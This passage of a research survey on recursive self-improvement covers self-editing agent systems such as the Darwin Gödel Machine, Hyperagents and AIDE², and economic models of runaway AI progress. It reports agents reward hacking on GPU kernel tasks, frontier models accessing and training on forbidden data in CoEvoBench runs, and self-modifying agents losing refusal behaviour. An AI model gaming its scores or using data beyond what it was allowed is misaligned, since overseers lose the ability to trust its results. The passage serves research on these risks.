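Shao and colleagues answer that nobody gave their agents harmful examples and that the problems arose from the agents' own activity. That distinguishes misevolution from experiments in which researchers deliberately train a model on insecure code, but not from ordinary forgetting, which needs no harmful examples either. Their main self-training results compare each model with its earlier version. To isolate the effect of self-modification, they would have to compare it with a model trained for the same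 length of time on tasks chosen by people. The o3 results also support the sceptic, because OpenAI's developers ran that training, not the model itself.

Forgetting cannot explain the results for memory and workflows, where the weights never changed. SE-Agent still had all its safety training when its refusal rate fell by 45 points. Self-modification isn't strictly necessary in these cases either. In the main experiment with records of past cases, the researchers wrote the records, and the models still followed them.

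Self-modification makes it harder for developers to intervene. A company that trains a model can mix safety examples into the data and test each saved version before continuing. When an agent writes its own tasks or memories, its developers have less control over the material, and each round builds on what the previous one produced. They can still run safety tests between rounds, as Shao and colleagues did every ten steps, and reject any version that fails.

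## Whether a better agent is also better at improving itself

A gain contributes to runaway self-improvement only if it helps the agent make further gains, but an agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at improving itself. For example, an agent that adds a list of common arithmetic mistakes to its instructions may solve more mathematics problems, but it will not write better code for its successor. A tool for editing parts of a file could help the agent both do its tasks and improve itself.

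Suppose agent A solves 60% of its tasks and gains 2 percentage points with each round of self-editing, while agent B solves 50% and gains 4. An acceptance rule based only on current scores prefers A. After five rounds both lineages solve 70%, and after that B's lineage is ahead. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026) calls the rate at which a branch of agents generates stronger descendants its "meta-productivity" and distinguishes it from the branch's current score. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses the term "recursive gain" for cases where a system helps produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources.

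To tell whether an agent has become better at improving itself, researchers have to compare two improvers that start from the same point with the same budget. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that a stronger final agent does not by itself show which part of the process got better. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a control that freezes the improver while the search for better task agents continues. If the unfrozen version does better, extra searching cannot explain the difference, so the improver has improved.

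The Darwin Gödel Machine paper included a control in which the editor stayed fixed. Its final score on SWE-bench was 11 points lower than the full system's, which suggests that agents that are better at programming are also better at editing their own code, at least when the benchmark consists of programming.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that a self-modifying system should choose which agents to modify by how well their descendants do. They call an agent and all its descendants a "clade", a term from biology. An agent's clade-metaproductivity is the expected quality of the best agent in its clade when the search ends. A search that knew this value exactly could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, under simplifying assumptions such as that proofs use no resources and that the reward depends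 only on the final agent.

Nobody knows the value in advance, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from the tests so far:

clade estimate = tests passed in the clade / tests attempted in the clade

In this invented example, the two measures disagree.

| | Own tests passed | Descendants' tests passed | Own score | Clade estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 12 of 20 | 15 of 40 | 60% | 45% |
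| Agent B | 9 of 20 | 25 of 40 | 45% | 57% |

To choose a parent, the program draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near its clade estimate, then picks the agent with the highest number. The distribution is wide for a clade with few tests, so a new branch can still be chosen. The program tests agents one task at a time, so it can drop an agent that keeps failing. It adds new agents slowly: after N tests the archive holds about N^0.6 agents, or 55 after 800 tests.

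After the runs, Wang and colleagues checked how well each measure predicted the best score among an agent's descendants. For the clade estimate, they left out the agent itself and the branch containing the best descendant, so that the estimate did not include the score it was meant to predict. The table gives the correlations, weighted by the number of tests behind each estimate.

| Measure | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
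|---|---|---|
| Agent's own score, in SICA's run | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Agent's own score, in the Darwin Gödel Machine's run | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Clade estimate, in the Huxley-Gödel Machine's run | 0.78 | 0.63 |

An agent's own score therefore accounted for at most a fifth of the variation in its descendants' performance. Without the weighting, the clade estimate's lead shrinks on SWE-bench (0.51 against 0.44 and 0.41) but grows on Polyglot.

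Some of the mismatch is probably noise, since an agent's own score is based on many fewer tests than the clade estimate. Clade success is also an imperfect measure of skill at improving, because a descendant's success depends both on the tools it inherits from its ancestor and on how well the ancestor edited it, and the estimate does not separate the two.

Given 800 task attempts and the same starting agent, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% and SICA 50.0%. The first two differ by only two tasks, which is too few to rank them. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half the processor time of the Darwin Gödel Machine, partly because it edits and tests many agents in parallel. In a longer run with 8,000 attempts on the full benchmark, its score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The resulting agent also solved 40.1% of the tasks in a related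 benchmark not used in the run, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor.

### Letting the agent edit its editor

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a separate model suggests what to change, and no agent can alter that step. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single editable program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including the meta agent's own code. The first version is deliberately simple. Its task agent makes one call to a language model, and its meta agent is given the locations of the code and earlier results and may change anything in the program. The rules for testing agents and choosing parents stay fixed.

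For 100 rounds, the system worked simultaneously on predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper and writing the reward functions that train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores on held-out tasks over five runs.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Editable meta agent | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Meta agent frozen at the start | 0.0 | 0.213 |
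| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

Freezing the meta agent removed all of the median gain on paper review and about half of it on robot rewards. The version with an editable meta agent did at least as well as the version people had adapted to these tasks, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether skill at improving agents carries over to an unrelated task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They took agents from the earlier runs, froze each one's meta agent, and gave it 50 rounds to produce better graders. The measure, imp@50, is the best grader's gain in held-out accuracy over the initial task agent.

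| Carried over from the earlier runs | Median imp@50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing in the same test. The hyperagents had given themselves a record of every version's scores and a memory for conclusions and plans. In one note in that memory, a hyperagent wrote that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, version 64 was better balanced, and the next version should combine the two.

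This is the most direct evidence that an agent can learn to improve agents and use the skill elsewhere. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because the starting agents scored zero on paper review and mathematics grading only because their answers were in the wrong format. The underlying model already had some ability at both. A meta agent can therefore make a large gain immediately by fixing the format, and imp@50 doesn't separate that gain from any real improvement in grading.

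A longer test found a much smaller benefit from earlier experience. The hyperagents could again edit everything, and they had 200 rounds. Those with earlier experience reached 0.640 in mathematics grading, while those starting from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experienced hyperagents started ahead, but the others nearly caught up. Runaway growth would have widened the lead, unless the task left too little room for improvement. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) likewise treats "recursively self-improving" and "unboundedly self-improving" as different claims.

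### AIDE²: a research agent under revision

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* reports on AIDE², which Weco AI built to improve an agent that does AI research. Doing AI research is closer to self-improvement than fixing bugs or reviewing papers.

AIDE² consists of two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives a program and a score to raise, such as the accuracy of a trained model. It edits the program repeatedly until it has spent a fixed sum on model calls and computing, then submits one version. In the outer loop, another agent reads earlier research agents' code and grades, and rewrites the best agent so far. Each rewritten agent then runs the inner loop on three kinds of task: training models, devising algorithms for optimisation problems and improving scaffolds.

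The research agent sees only a public score while it works. Its grade is its average score on private data across all tasks, and a rewrite replaces the incumbent only if its grade is higher. About a quarter of the rewrites that the outer loop graded and rejected had beaten the incumbent on the public score. Every version has the same budget per task, so an agent cannot raise its grade by using a larger one.

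In eight days the outer loop produced 99 rewrites and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The incumbent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had spent two years developing, scored 0.749. In two repeat runs, the loop accepted two rewrites in one and four in the other.

The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence by itself. If 100 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, a rule that accepts each version that beats the previous best score would accept about four rewrites on average (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100). Results on four benchmarks that were not used to select versions are more informative. Higher is better in every column.

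| Agent | ALE-Bench (algorithms) | MLE-Bench (training models) | FML-Bench (machine learning research) | WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 1536 | 0.678 | 15.0% | 0.262 |
| Version 47 | 1713 | 0.730 | 19.7% | 0.798 |
| Version 85 | 1790 | 0.722 | 19.9% | 0.793 |
| Human-built agent | 1511 | 0.708 | 19.6% | 0.404 |

The improvement extends beyond the training tasks. In weather forecasting, which was not one of them, both improved versions found nearly the same changes to a forecasting program in all three attempts. The starting version and the human-built agent each found a comparable solution at most once. But most of the progress came early. By version 47, the lineage had made all of its eventual gain on two benchmarks, nearly all of it on a third and 70% of it on ALE-Bench.

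The starting version always builds on its highest-scoring program and puts the whole history of its attempts into every prompt. Version 85 switches between five styles of solution, regularly tries to improve its best program in a different style, and reads a short summary of the history. On two of the benchmarks, its prompts are about 50 times shorter than the starting version's by the end of a run, so the same money can buy more attempts. On ALE-Bench, the small model Gemini 3 Flash with version 85 beat the much stronger Claude Fable 5 with the starting version at the same budget.

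Other changes had less effect. One rule was meant to keep the agent from choosing a program that had scored well by luck, but it never changed the agent's choice. Another change repaired a private scoring script that crashed on all of a task's test cases whenever one of them failed. That repair may have raised the grade within the run without making the agent a better researcher, though it cannot explain the gains on the other benchmarks.

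### Less reward hacking without being asked

Weco's researchers also measured reward hacking on 38 combinations of a GPU kernel and a model that uses it. They counted a combination as hacked if the kernel was more than 2% faster when tested alone but, in real training, either lost over half of that speed-up or crashed. The rate fell from 55% for the starting version of the agent to 39% for version 47 and 32% for version 85, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. The total drop of nine combinations is probably more than chance, but the drop of three between versions 47 and 85 could be chance.

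The selection used no kernel tasks. The private grade may still have discouraged reward hacking, because exploiting the public score doesn't help an agent that is graded on other data. Version 85 also adds a reminder to every code-writing prompt that the result will be graded on a hidden test and that robust solutions are preferable. It is unknown which of the rewrites lowered the rate. The result shows that selecting for ability need not make reward hacking worse from round to round, at least when the acceptance rule uses a score that the agent cannot see.

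### The ignition test

Throughout the eight-day run, the human-built agent did all the rewriting, each time editing the latest accepted version. The run therefore shows that an agent that stays the same can make repeated improvements, but it did not test whether the improved agents would have been better at making them.

Weco's researchers tested this separately in what they called the ignition test. They put version 47 in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps and the human-built agent in charge for another three. In all six runs, the agent to be improved was version 47. The final grades averaged 0.780 with version 47 in charge and 0.782 with the human-built agent in charge. The runs led by version 47 came close to their final grades after about 20 steps, while those led by the human-built agent took about 40.

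If the difference in speed is real, better agents find improvements sooner, which is one way growth can run away. The researchers consider the test inconclusive with only three runs each, and they say that enough runs to settle the question would cost too much. The final grades would be a poor guide in any case. All the averages are within 0.004 of the original run's 0.778, which may mean that scaffold changes could do little more to raise grades on these tasks with Gemini 3 Flash. A good improver and an excellent one would then reach about the same grade, and only the number of steps they took could distinguish them.

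### Large first steps, small later ones

In November 2026, Xiao, Wang and colleagues had five frontier models each try to improve a small agent (*CoEvoBench*, 2026). Each had 24 hours, four graphics processors and $100 worth of help from a teacher model. The small agent combined an untuned model of 9 billion weights with a basic scaffold, and the frontier models could change either part. Each frontier model had to keep improving a system it had already improved, as a runaway loop requires, although it was not modifying itself.

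The benchmark covers five fields, including software repair, operating a computer terminal and customer service for a telephone company. In each field, the frontier model had full access to some tasks, received only its scores on a second set, and had no access to the final test. Each model had three runs per field, for a total of 75. The table gives a weighted average over the fields.

| System | Average test score |
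|---|---|
| Small agent at the start | 1.1% |
| Improved by Kimi K3 | 7.9% |
| Improved by Qwen3.8-max | 9.4% |
| Improved by GLM-5.3 | 12.2% |
| Improved by Claude Opus 5 | 24.2% |
| Improved by GPT-6 Astra | 31.2% |
| Company-tuned model with a good scaffold | 37.4% |

The five models vary widely in how well they improve other agents. GPT-6 Astra closed more than four fifths of the gap to the company-tuned system, while the weakest model closed less than a fifth. However, these differences come from how companies trained the models, not from changes the models made to themselves.

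Within a run, progress slowed quickly. The first candidate that a model submitted for scoring typically brought about three quarters of the total gain, and it brought the largest gain in 25 of the 28 runs that improved the agent and broke no rules. If every gain were a fixed fraction q of the one before, the first would make up 1 − q of the total, so three quarters implies a loop gain q of about 0.25, far below the 1 that a self-sustaining loop needs. This estimate is rough and probably too low, because the starting agent often failed for simple reasons, such as not following the required action format, and the first candidate could fix several of these problems at once.

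New records become rarer over a run by chance alone, so Xiao and colleagues took the runs with at least five candidates and shuffled the order of the candidates within each run. Candidates in the first half of the later work set new records more often in the real order than in the shuffled orders, but those in the second half did not.

### Where the loop breaks

Xiao and colleagues compared how GPT-6 Astra and Qwen3.8-max worked. Both could diagnose failures, rewrite the scaffold and train the small model, but they used the results differently.

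On software repair, Astra first found out how much the scaffold alone could raise the score, then tried a brief training run and stopped training when the score fell. Qwen trained before checking whether training would help. When its trained model did no better on terminal tasks, Qwen attributed this to a lack of data, built a larger training set and trained again. It also often chose its final candidate by the score on tasks it had used for training, which a model can do well on by memorising them. Over all its runs, Qwen trained almost twice as often as Astra, but the trained weights it submitted added 1.1 points on average, compared with 13.0 for Astra's.

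Even for Astra, later gains were hard to achieve, partly because later changes sometimes undid earlier gains, which then had to be restored. In one run on everyday app tasks, training raised the number of solved tasks from 30 to 35 out of 51. Astra then improved the scaffold. With the new scaffold, the untrained model solved 38 tasks and the trained model only 34, because the trained model had learned habits that suited the old scaffold. Retraining raised the number to 42. Across 35 systems with trained weights, replacing the scaffold with a generally better one cut the average score from 19.8% to 2.6%.

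The score of 42 also overstated the system's ability, because Astra had picked it as the best of many candidates on those same 51 tasks. On 51 new tasks, it solved 22.

An audit found that the models had accessed forbidden data in 22 of the 75 runs and had trained on it in six. Kimi, Qwen and GLM accounted for 20 of the 22 runs, Opus 5 for two and Astra for none. In this experiment, unlike in PostTrainBench, the best improver also accessed forbidden data least often. For runs with violations, Xiao and colleagues restored the untrained weights before the final test.

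### Would more attempts do as well?

A sceptic could reply that many of these systems improve only because they get more attempts. Searching for a better scaffold means running the agent on the tasks many times, and an agent also does better if it just gets several attempts at each task. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using three models on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with five attempts per task for each approach. The agent had only its own judgement in one condition and could check its work against each task's real tests in the other.

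| Method | Own judgement | Real tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts, best one chosen | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 76.9% |
| Five rounds of scaffold evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Scaffold rewritten separately for each task | 71.8% | 75.5% |

Evolving a shared scaffold produced about the same scores as leaving it unchanged, and separate attempts scored higher with or without real tests. Although GPT-5.4 is a strong model, its score fell from 75.3% to 69.7% when the scaffold evolved without real tests.

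The comparison favours repeated attempts because an agent at work seldom has a perfect test to tell it which of five attempts is right. It also has to make the extra attempts on every task, whereas a better scaffold only has to be built once. The scaffold's advantage depends on it helping with new tasks, and Wang and colleagues found only limited transfer when they tested this.

Scaffold evolution, which rewrites the scaffold for each game, did beat repeated revision on long games. The margin was 80% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of games whose rules the player has to discover, and 11% on another set of games. The games left more room for improvement, gave detailed feedback and behaved in ways that were new to the model.

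The objection therefore weakens any claim based on higher scores on the tasks used for the search. It has less force against AIDE², whose versions were compared at equal budgets on tasks outside the run. But those budgets exclude the resources used to produce and test 99 rewrites, so whether the search was worthwhile depends on how much work the final agent does afterward.

### Ceilings and the strength of the model

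Another objection is that experiments like these could never have shown runaway growth. Gains on a score with a maximum must eventually shrink to nothing, as Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) prove in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, and a model with fixed weights may limit what any scaffold can achieve. Levelling off is also weak evidence of its cause, since human programmers changed less and less code from one edit to the next in much the same way before AI tools existed.

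This is a good reason not to conclude too much from flat curves, but the question is still testable. Two improvers that start from the same agent face the same ceiling, and the better one should reach it in fewer rounds. Imp@50 and the ignition test both compare improvers in this way, and more runs of the ignition test would be more informative than another long curve from a single system.

A fixed model may also limit how well an agent can improve its own methods. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model designed its own improvement process as it went along. This process beat the established procedures when the model was strong, but lost to them when it was medium. This result and the wide spread in CoEvoBench suggest that skill at improving depends more on the underlying model than on the edits an agent makes around it, so a loop that changes only the scaffold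 leaves the more important part, the model, unchanged.

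## The conditions under which improvement would sustain itself

A loop that improves the model as well as the scaffold has more room to grow, but whether it runs away still depends on its loop gain, the size of each gain relative to the one before. For a first gain g and a loop gain q below 1, all the gains together add up to

total gain = g / (1 − q)

The table shows what becomes of a first gain of 10% in a system's ability to do AI research.

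| Loop gain | Second gain | Tenth gain | Total after ten rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.02% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 3.9% | 65% | 100% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 100% | no limit |
| 1.1 | 11% | 23.6% | 159% | no limit |

A loop can therefore matter a great deal without running away. At 0.9 it turns a gain of 10% into one of 100%.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of k new ones. While k was below 1, the neutron level rose and then levelled off each time Enrico Fermi had the control rod pulled out a little further. At a k of 1.0006, the level kept rising and doubled every two minutes. It rose this slowly because the reaction depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that emerge after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given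 a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a runaway therefore depends on the generation time as well as the loop gain, k.

### Three kinds of growth

When rounds are short and frequent, a differential equation can replace the sum. Let y be ability, starting at 1:

dy/dt = y^(1−β)

The left side is how fast ability grows. The number β reflects how much harder progress becomes as ability rises, after subtracting the help that greater ability provides.

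| β | Ability at time t | At t = 1 | At t = 1.9 | At t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 2.3 | 3.8 | 36 |
| 0 | e^t | 2.7 | 6.7 | 22,026 |
| −0.5 | 1 / (1 − t/2)² | 4 | 400 | – |

When β is above zero, ability keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls. At zero, the percentage growth rate is constant, so ability grows exponentially. This corresponds to a loop gain of 1 if the gains are percentages. Below zero, the percentage growth rate rises, and the curve reaches infinity at time −1/β, here at t = 2. Real ability would not become infinite, so something the equation leaves out must limit growth by then.

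In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) explains how automating research can push β below zero. In a standard economic model, technology A improves at a rate proportional to L^λ × A^(1−d), where L is research labour, λ is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way, and d measures how quickly the easy ideas run out. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the efficiency of AI doubles the number of AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. The exponent on A then becomes 1 + λ − d, and growth accelerates if λ is greater than d.

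The ratio λ/d is the return to research effort, r. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI, which Ho and Whitfill derived from historical data. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. Chan and colleagues warn that the estimates rest on limited data and simplified models.

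### Multiplying along the loop

People still do much of the research, so the present loop is weaker than a fully automated one. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) break the present loop into links and estimate the strength of each as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. The strength of a whole loop is the product of its elasticities. If a 1% increase in A raises B by 2%, and a 1% increase in B raises A by 0.4%, then a 1% increase in A leads to a further 0.8% increase in A. When several loops run through the same quantity, their strengths add up.

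The main loop runs from better algorithms to more able models, from more able models to more research effort, and from more effort back to better algorithms. It sustains itself if

(return to research) × (response of effort to ability) × (response of ability to efficiency) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because the efficiency of training algorithms and the main research inputs both roughly tripled each year. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72), and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. For improvement to sustain itself, the response of effort to ability must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more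 productive.

The observed speedup is nearer 9% per point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the company's staff reported working about four times as fast with AI. A fourfold speedup over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

Suppose researchers make training 10% more efficient. With these numbers, the index rises by 6.5 × ln 1.1, or 0.62 points, which increases research effort by 5.5%. With a return of 1, that eventually makes training another 5.5% more efficient. The loop gain is 0.56, meaning each improvement is about 0.56 times the one before. Later rounds add 3.1%, 1.7%, 1.0% and so on, and the original 10% grows to about 24% in total.

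That result is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold speed-up very likely too high, and they cite a survey in which technical workers reported a speed-up of 1.4 to 2 times. They also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year when counting all stages of training, which would raise the return to research to ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1. The table shows the loop gain for each combination.

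| Speed-up from 16 points of ability | Algorithms improve threefold a year | Algorithms improve tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Fourfold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the two high values together cross the threshold. Even they may fall short, because the calculation assumes that research inputs still only triple each year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If inputs are growing faster than the calculation assumes, each unit of effort is achieving less.

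Company budgets offer another way to estimate how strongly research effort responds to AI ability. If companies divide their spending efficiently, this response equals γ × S, where S is the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, a figure no company publishes. The factor γ compares the effect of one point of ability with that of running more copies of the same AI, and older estimates put it between 0.15 and 0.3. If γ is 0.3, S would have to exceed half for the loop to sustain itself. If γ is 0.15, the loop would fall just short even if all research spending went on running AI researchers.

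Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appears to be strengthening. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and a point of ability probably adds more to research now than it did at the start. The calculation also omits slower loops in which revenue from more able AI pays for more chips.

### Narrow ability and growth spurts

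The index measures ability in general, but the loop depends only on the abilities that improve algorithms. AI could get rapidly better at shortening training runs, where results are easy to check, while improving slowly at work with no clear test of success. Algorithms would then improve faster and faster with little effect on most of the economy. But progress on algorithms can also carry over to other work. For instance, a system built to optimise benchmarks might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help almost everywhere.

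Narrow progress can also reach a limit. Suppose two processes each use half the compute in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute, the run would still use half as much as before. Similarly, a GPU program that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at best double in speed. In both cases the loop gain may exceed 1 for a time and then drop, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt".

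### Crossing the threshold unnoticed

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold by following a small extra improvement through later development cycles:

R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how much an extra unit of ability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that increase left after testing, training and deployment, and σ is how much harder the extra ability makes further progress. Suppose the unit could raise productivity by 6%, half of that reaches the next system, and progress becomes 2% harder. Then R is 0.5 × 6 / 2 = 1.5, and small improvements grow from cycle to cycle. This can happen with people in the loop, provided they check and use the AI's contributions efficiently.

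The speed of research does not appear in the formula. More chips or staff strengthen the feedback, but they also use up the easy ideas sooner, and in this model the two effects cancel. Fast progress is therefore not a sign that R is above 1, and slow progress is not a sign that it is below. Just above the threshold, an extra improvement grows at the rate

v × σ × (R − 1) / (1 + v × σ × R × τ)

where v is the speed of progress and τ is the delay before an improvement helps to build the next system. Burtsev's illustrative starting values are v = 1/24 per year, σ = 2 and τ = half a year. With an R of 1.1, the rate is 0.8% a year, so a small lead would take almost 90 years to double. No benchmark could distinguish that from ordinary progress. Faster research raises the rate, but never beyond a factor of R per delay. With the same R and τ, even unlimited research speed would double the lead only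 every 3.6 years.

A loop can also drop back below the threshold as it exhausts the current methods and σ rises. In Burtsev's simulations, a system without feedback takes 72 years to get from 50% to 80% of the way to the limit of its methods. Feedback too weak to cross the threshold shortens this to 53 years. Somewhat stronger feedback shortens it to 12 years, even though R falls back below 1 before the 50% mark. The strongest feedback simulated shortens it to less than half a year. Burtsev chose the values of a, χ and σ to show different kinds of behaviour, and nobody has measured them, so these times are not forecasts. The ignition test in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, which compared two agents as improvers, came close to measuring this feedback but was inconclusive.

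### Several developers, one loop

Developers learn from each other by reading papers, hiring staff and using the same tools, so a loop can run through several companies. In an invented example with two laboratories, each improvement leads to a further one 0.7 times as large at the same laboratory and one 0.4 times as large at the other. Either laboratory alone would level off, but together they would keep improving, because each improvement leads to further ones totalling 1.1 times its size.

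| Cycle | New improvement at A | New improvement at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 13.3 |

The total grows by 10% per cycle because the combined loop gain is 0.7 + 0.4, or 1.1. Burtsev proves the general result for any number of developers, using the largest eigenvalue of the table of transfers between them. In one simulation, three closely connected developers, each below the threshold, moved from the 50% mark to the 80% mark in 2.8 years. Three developers that were more isolated took 6.1 years, although their research effort was a quarter higher. The effect requires developers to learn things from each other that they would not have discovered anyway, so sharing adds little if they all find the same improvements at about the same time.

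Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued in essays in 2008 and a live debate in 2011, partly over whether growth would come from one system or many. Yudkowsky expects high returns when intelligence improves itself. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from Homo erectus to modern humans as from Australopithecus to Homo erectus, so better brains did not become drastically harder to produce. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to redesign their own brains, whereas an AI could redesign itself. Hanson, as AI Impacts summarises his position, replies that most innovation consists of many small advances, so AI is unlikely to leap ahead without much warning. On this view, the world economy would speed up gradually as AI took over more of its work. The evolutionary argument is evidence about how hard better brains are to produce, but it is weaker evidence about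 feedback, because evolution could not use those brains to improve its own methods. Hanson's evidence counts against a single system racing ahead, but many small improvements can still cross the threshold together if developers share them.

### Rounds that shrink towards zero

The equation for dy/dt assumes that every gain helps immediately. In practice, developers have to finish training a model before it can help build the next one. Ord shows that, with this delay, the time per generation must shrink rapidly towards zero for growth to approach a vertical asymptote. If each generation takes at least a day, at most 365 fit into a year, and 365 finite gains add up to a finite total.

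Suppose the first round takes three months and each later round takes 80% as long as the one before. All the rounds, however many there are, fit within

3 / (1 − 0.8) = 15 months

The tenth round takes 12 days, the twentieth takes 1.3 days, and the fiftieth takes less than two and a half minutes. The gains don't have to grow, since adding one point per round would take ability past any given level before the 15 months ended. But the rounds have to shorten fast enough. If the second takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on, the total time has no limit, so there is no asymptote.

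A round of improvement probably has a minimum length. A large training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, although developers can shorten the loop by improving an existing model instead of training a new one. If the minimum in the example is a week, the loop reaches it after 12 rounds, or about 14 months. If each later round raises ability by 5%, ability then grows exponentially, almost thirteenfold a year. Ord considers a similar course plausible, in which growth speeds up while the rounds get shorter, continues at a steady and much faster rate, and finally levels off. Scaffold edits are much quicker, but Ord expects a loop that relies on them alone to run out of improvements soon, because the model stays the same.

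Growth can be dangerously fast even without an asymptote. A constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year. Nobody can tell from a limited stretch of data whether an asymptote lies ahead, because that depends on what happens in all the later rounds. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

### When more researchers need more chips

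Testing a new algorithm takes computing power as well as labour. If labour can replace computing power, a growing workforce of AI researchers can keep speeding up progress on the same chips, for example by designing experiments more carefully. If not, the extra researchers will be left waiting for experiments to run.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily companies replace labour with compute when their relative prices change. If it is above 1, each can largely replace the other, while below 1 a shortage of either holds back research. They obtained two very different estimates from 27 yearly observations of wages, staff numbers and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

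The first estimate is 2.58. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that labour's share of costs fell, as one would expect if compute can replace labour.

The other estimate is −0.10. It assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, so the relevant quantity is the number of experiments near that size that a company can afford. Each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies devoted a growing share of their spending to them, which suggests that they needed them. The model does not allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

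The table shows what the difference would mean if compute stayed fixed and labour grew. It assumes that both inputs start with equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times |
| 0 | unchanged | unchanged |

If the elasticity is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and growth can become explosive only if discoveries make further discoveries so much easier that even a constant human workforce would be enough to cause it. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, so whether growth can become explosive depends largely on which estimate of the elasticity is right.

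The data cannot settle this question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every company. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. The two sources may define research and training differently, but the gap shows how uncertain the figures for research compute are.

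Researchers can already predict some results for large models from small experiments, so they can learn more with limited compute. But if a small experiment always replaces one a thousand times larger, compute still limits progress, though at a higher level. That limit would disappear only if the predictions kept improving as models grew. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve the predictions, and they call the evidence on compute mixed.

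A shortage of data could also slow the loop. Internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can instead learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the results. AI research partly shares this advantage, since an agent can often measure whether a change made training faster.

### A fixed set of possible changes

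The "stationarity dichotomy" of Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describes another limit on self-improvement. If an agent can reach only a fixed set of changes, its quality has a maximum, and its gains must shrink towards zero. For gains to stay above some fixed size forever, the set of reachable changes must keep growing. An agent might enlarge that set by writing a tool that lets it test kinds of edits it could not check before. Even with a larger set, its gains may still shrink.

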